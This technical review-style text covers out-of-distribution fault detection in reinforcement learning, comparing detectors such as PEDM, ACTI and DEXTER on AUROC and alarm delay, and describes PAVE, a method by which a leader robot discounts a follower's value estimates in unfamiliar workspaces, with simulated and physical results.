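A lower threshold gives earlier alarms but more false ones. The follow-up *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026), published in November, set nearly all thresholds so that about 5% of normal steps would exceed them. PEDM's average delay was then 12.5 steps, though on different faults and environments. But a 5% rate means about 25 false alarms in a normal 500-step episode. A robot acting 50 times a second would produce 150 a minute, and its operators would soon learn to ignore them.

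Frequent false alarms also make the detection delay look shorter. If they occurred at random on 5% of steps, the first one after the onset would come after 19 steps on average, even if the detector had not responded to the fault at all. Real false alarms tend to cluster, which would usually make the wait longer, but a delay of 12.5 steps is still less impressive than it seems.

A monitor can reduce false alarms by requiring several unusual steps before it reacts. *DEEDEE* (2025) describes detectors that instead use *conformal prediction*, a method for setting thresholds from held-out normal data with statistical guarantees. These detectors still depend on a good model of normal transitions.

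### How well the rankings agree

The November follow-up covered six environments, from LunarLander to a simulated humanoid robot, with ten separately trained agents in each. It compared 15 detectors, including the original eight. PEDM again scored highest of the eight, with a mean AUROC of 0.917, followed by time-series features (0.898), ensemble disagreement (0.864), the reconstruction score (0.861) and the Mahalanobis distance (0.827). The order was the same as in July, except that the flexible density estimate fell from third to seventh.

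The higher scores don't mean that the detectors had improved, because the main comparison used only the four faults that the researchers could vary in a controlled way in all six environments. In July, the best detector for each of these faults had already scored at least 0.919. The comparison excluded delayed observations and the fault tied to one action, which did not meet this condition in four of the six environments.

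A new detector called ACTI had the highest average, 0.958. It trains one network to predict each change of state forwards and another to predict it backwards, then compares how well the two predictions fit. Its score is how far this comparison differs from what is normal at that time step, averaged over the last 20 steps. Mittag and colleagues recommend using only the forward network, because that version had a statistically indistinguishable AUROC and raised alarms about two steps earlier.

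Simpler parts of ACTI's design explain more of the result. On medium-strength faults, averaging over 20 steps raised the AUROC from 0.929 to 0.969 but delayed alarms by four steps. Correcting for the time step added 0.009 and brought alarms forward by 16 steps. ACTI's advantage over PEDM was largest for the mildest faults, where ACTI scored 0.923 and PEDM scored 0.827. ACTI also took under 2 microseconds per step, compared with 222 microseconds for PEDM, which matters for a monitor that must keep up with a fast robot.

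Detectors that compare predictions with what happens also did better in earlier tests. Danesh and Fern (2021), in *Out-of-Distribution Dynamics Detection*, tested several in seven environments, with 1,000 faulty episodes for each fault. Their best method was an ensemble of five networks that use earlier readings to predict a range of future ones. Using five networks instead of one raised the AUROC in every environment, for example from 0.78 to 0.85 for a walking robot.

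Danesh and Fern's detectors raised alarms about five to seven steps after unfamiliar conditions began, but also on roughly 10% of normal steps. A detector that raised alarms at random at that rate would have an average delay of nine steps. Danesh and Fern called for false-alarm rates to fall by orders of magnitude. They also compared steps before and after the change within the same episode, so scores that rose as the episode went on may have inflated their AUROCs.

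According to *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning* (Nasvytis, Sandbrink and colleagues, 2024), Haider and colleagues found that PEDM tied with Danesh and Fern's method on the 2021 faults but did better on almost all of a new set of faults that changed the environment's physics, such as its gravity.

Nasvytis and colleagues then looked for faults that PEDM would miss. A smudge on a camera lens, for example, causes similar errors in one image after another. They trained agents with random noise in their observations, then made each noise value depend on earlier ones without making the noise stronger. PEDM's average AUROC was 0.59. Their detector, DEXTER, computes many statistics over ten steps for each reading and measures how easily random splits of the data isolate the result. It beat all the other detectors in 17 of these 18 tests. In one test, it scored 0.99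 and PEDM scored 0.50.

On faults like those Haider and colleagues used, DEXTER did better when the fault was mild, and PEDM usually did better when it was severe. For an agent balancing a pole on a cart, PEDM scored 0.98 and DEXTER 0.55 when the noise in the agent's actions was severe. When the noise was mild, PEDM scored 0.66 and DEXTER 0.75.

In the November follow-up, DEXTER scored 0.780 on the mildest faults, below PEDM's 0.827, so the follow-up doesn't confirm DEXTER's advantage on mild faults. However, it used different faults and a stricter comparison with normal episodes at the same step. The studies agree more clearly that prediction errors reveal sudden changes in physics well, and that statistics over several steps can reveal patterns that a single step doesn't contain.

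### A change in conditions is not an error in value

All these tests count an alarm as correct if it comes after conditions have changed. None of them compares the agent's value estimate with the return it later collects. A detector can therefore score perfectly without showing whether the agent is overconfident.

For five of the nine recorded faults in OOD-RL-Bench, including random noise and delayed observations, the researchers altered the recording after the flight. The agent had flown with correct readings, so these faults could not have affected its actions or value estimates. Time-series features detected the noise with an AUROC of 0.999, even though it had no effect on the landing.

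Danesh and Fern ran their agents with the faults present and measured the effect on reward. In all seven environments, changes to the physics reduced reward more on average than faulty sensors did, but were harder to detect. The table shows four of the environments, with each AUROC averaged over four detectors.

| Environment | Normal reward | Reward with sensor faults | Reward with changed physics | AUROC for sensor faults | AUROC for changed physics |
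|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LunarLander | 214 | 147 | 104 | 0.92 | 0.80 |
| CartPole | 500 | 435 | 409 | 0.93 | 0.81 |
| Ant | 3,297 | 2,186 | 2,009 | 0.96 | 0.77 |
| Hopper | 2,678 | 1,896 | 1,539 | 0.95 | 0.79 |

This comparison covers only two broad groups of faults and excludes any that made the agent fail almost immediately. It still suggests that the faults a monitor detects most easily aren't necessarily the most harmful.

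An agent's reward can fall without its value estimate becoming overconfident. Suppose stronger gravity cuts the lander's return from 214 to 104. If the agent's value estimate also falls to 104, the estimate is still accurate. If it stays at 214, it is 110 too high.

A value estimate can be wrong even when a dynamics model's predictions are accurate. The rules of Go determine the board after each move, so a good model would predict the board correctly throughout KataGo's lost games. Sims and colleagues also found value errors with a perfect model. PEDM would have given a low anomaly score in both cases. The unusual activations in adversarial robot games suggest that a detector that monitors the agent's own network may do better.

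Diaz-Bone and colleagues tested uncertainty against actual value error. Researchers could adapt that test to states that follow a fault and check whether high alarm scores coincide with large overestimates. This should be possible for the four live faults in OOD-RL-Bench, which already has a simulator and an agent with Q-values.

### A drop-off point that the partner never used

Research on cooperating robots gives a clearer example of an unfamiliar situation causing a value error. In *Leave It Better Than Found* (Gomez Andreu, Amir and colleagues, 2026), one robot (the leader) finishes a task and leaves the workspace to another (the follower). For example, a cleaning robot that moves a table may block the next robot's path. The two robots have never trained together, so the follower shares its value function with the leader, which uses it to predict how useful each arrangement of the workspace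 would be to the follower.

In one simulation, the leader carries an object to one of three drop-off points in a warehouse, and the follower collects it from there. The follower trained only with the left and right points. Its value function interpolates between them and gives the central point a high value too. In one version of the task, the follower can't collect anything from the centre, so the true value there is very low.

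The leader plans by generating hundreds of possible action sequences, keeping the best and trying variations of them. This search tends to find places that the follower's value function overrates. The method, called PAVE, therefore reduces the weight of values for unfamiliar workspaces. The leader maximizes

leader's return + 4 × (1 − β) × follower's value

with both terms scaled by the returns the robots collected in earlier runs, so that 0 is a poor result and 1 a good one. The uncertainty β depends on d, the average distance from the proposed workspace to the five most similar ones in the follower's training data:

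β = (d − τ) / (d_max − τ), limited to between 0 and 1

Here τ and d_max are the distances below which 95% and 99.9% of a sample of training workspaces fall. β is 0 for a familiar workspace, which keeps its full value, and 1 for a very unfamiliar one, whose value counts as 0, roughly the worst result the follower has had.

Suppose the follower's value function gives 0.8 for the left point and 0.9 for the centre. Without the uncertainty term, the leader chooses the centre. If β is 0 for the left point and 1 for the centre, the weighted values are 0.8 and 0, so the leader chooses the left. Gomez Andreu and colleagues show a run in which the choice changes this way.

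### Results with and without the uncertainty term

The table shows how often the follower succeeded, averaged over six repetitions with different random seeds.

| Task | Leader ignores the follower | Value without uncertainty term | Value with uncertainty term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse, all points usable | 99% | 58% | 100% |
| Warehouse, centre unusable | 50% | 33% | 90% |
| Warehouse, centre usable but not in training | 85% | 74% | 98% |
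| Pushing an obstacle aside | 46% | 85% | 84% |
| Positioning a robot arm | 33% | 94% | 81% |

In all three warehouse tasks, using the follower's value estimates without the uncertainty term was worse than ignoring them. The value function also assigned high values outside the drop-off points, in places where no handover was possible. Some leaders therefore failed at their own task as well. In the ordinary warehouse, the leader's success rate fell from almost 100% to 56%, and adding the uncertainty term restored it to 100%.

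In the last task, the leader drives a platform that carries the follower, a robot arm, toward an object. The arm had trained only with objects in a cone in front of the platform, but its value function also gave sensible values to other positions nearby, which helped the leader find a good place to stop. The uncertainty term discarded these values along with any errors, and the follower's success rate fell from 94% to 81%.

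The distance measure reflects only how unfamiliar a workspace is, not whether the value estimate is accurate, so it corrected a serious overestimate in one task and penalized a good estimate in another. The correction works well in the warehouse partly because the leader has a familiar alternative.

New data can correct the error more directly. After the researchers retrained leaders on the follower's actual results, the follower succeeded 98% of the time with the centre unusable, compared with 90% for PAVE. It succeeded more than 99% of the time in the robot arm task. But this retraining requires the two robots to practise together, which PAVE is designed to avoid.

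PAVE has some practical advantages over the offline methods that need a separate penalty for each dataset, because its thresholds come directly from the follower's training data and its weight of 4 was the same in every task. However, the robots must describe the workspace in the same way, and the distances between descriptions must be meaningful. This is easier for the position of a box than for a camera image. The researchers also left out robots that succeeded at their own task less than 70% of the time, so the results give little evidence about partners with generally poor value functions. A dishonest partner could also send false values.

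### A test on physical robots

Mittag et al. and Nasvytis et al. tested their detectors only in simulation, and both groups name this as a limitation. Gomez Andreu et al. also tried PAVE on two small wheeled robots, a leader and a follower. The leader had to push a box, which represented a table, away from virtual dirt without blocking the follower's path. A camera system tracked the robots and the box.

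Over 20 trials with different starting positions, the follower succeeded 6 times when the leader ignored it and 14 times with PAVE. The leader always completed its own task. It sometimes needed several pushes because the real box had more friction than the simulated one, but it could replan after each attempt.

The physical trials show that a robot can use another robot's value function outside simulation. They did not include a version without the uncertainty term, so the evidence that this term prevents overconfident choices comes only from the simulated tasks.
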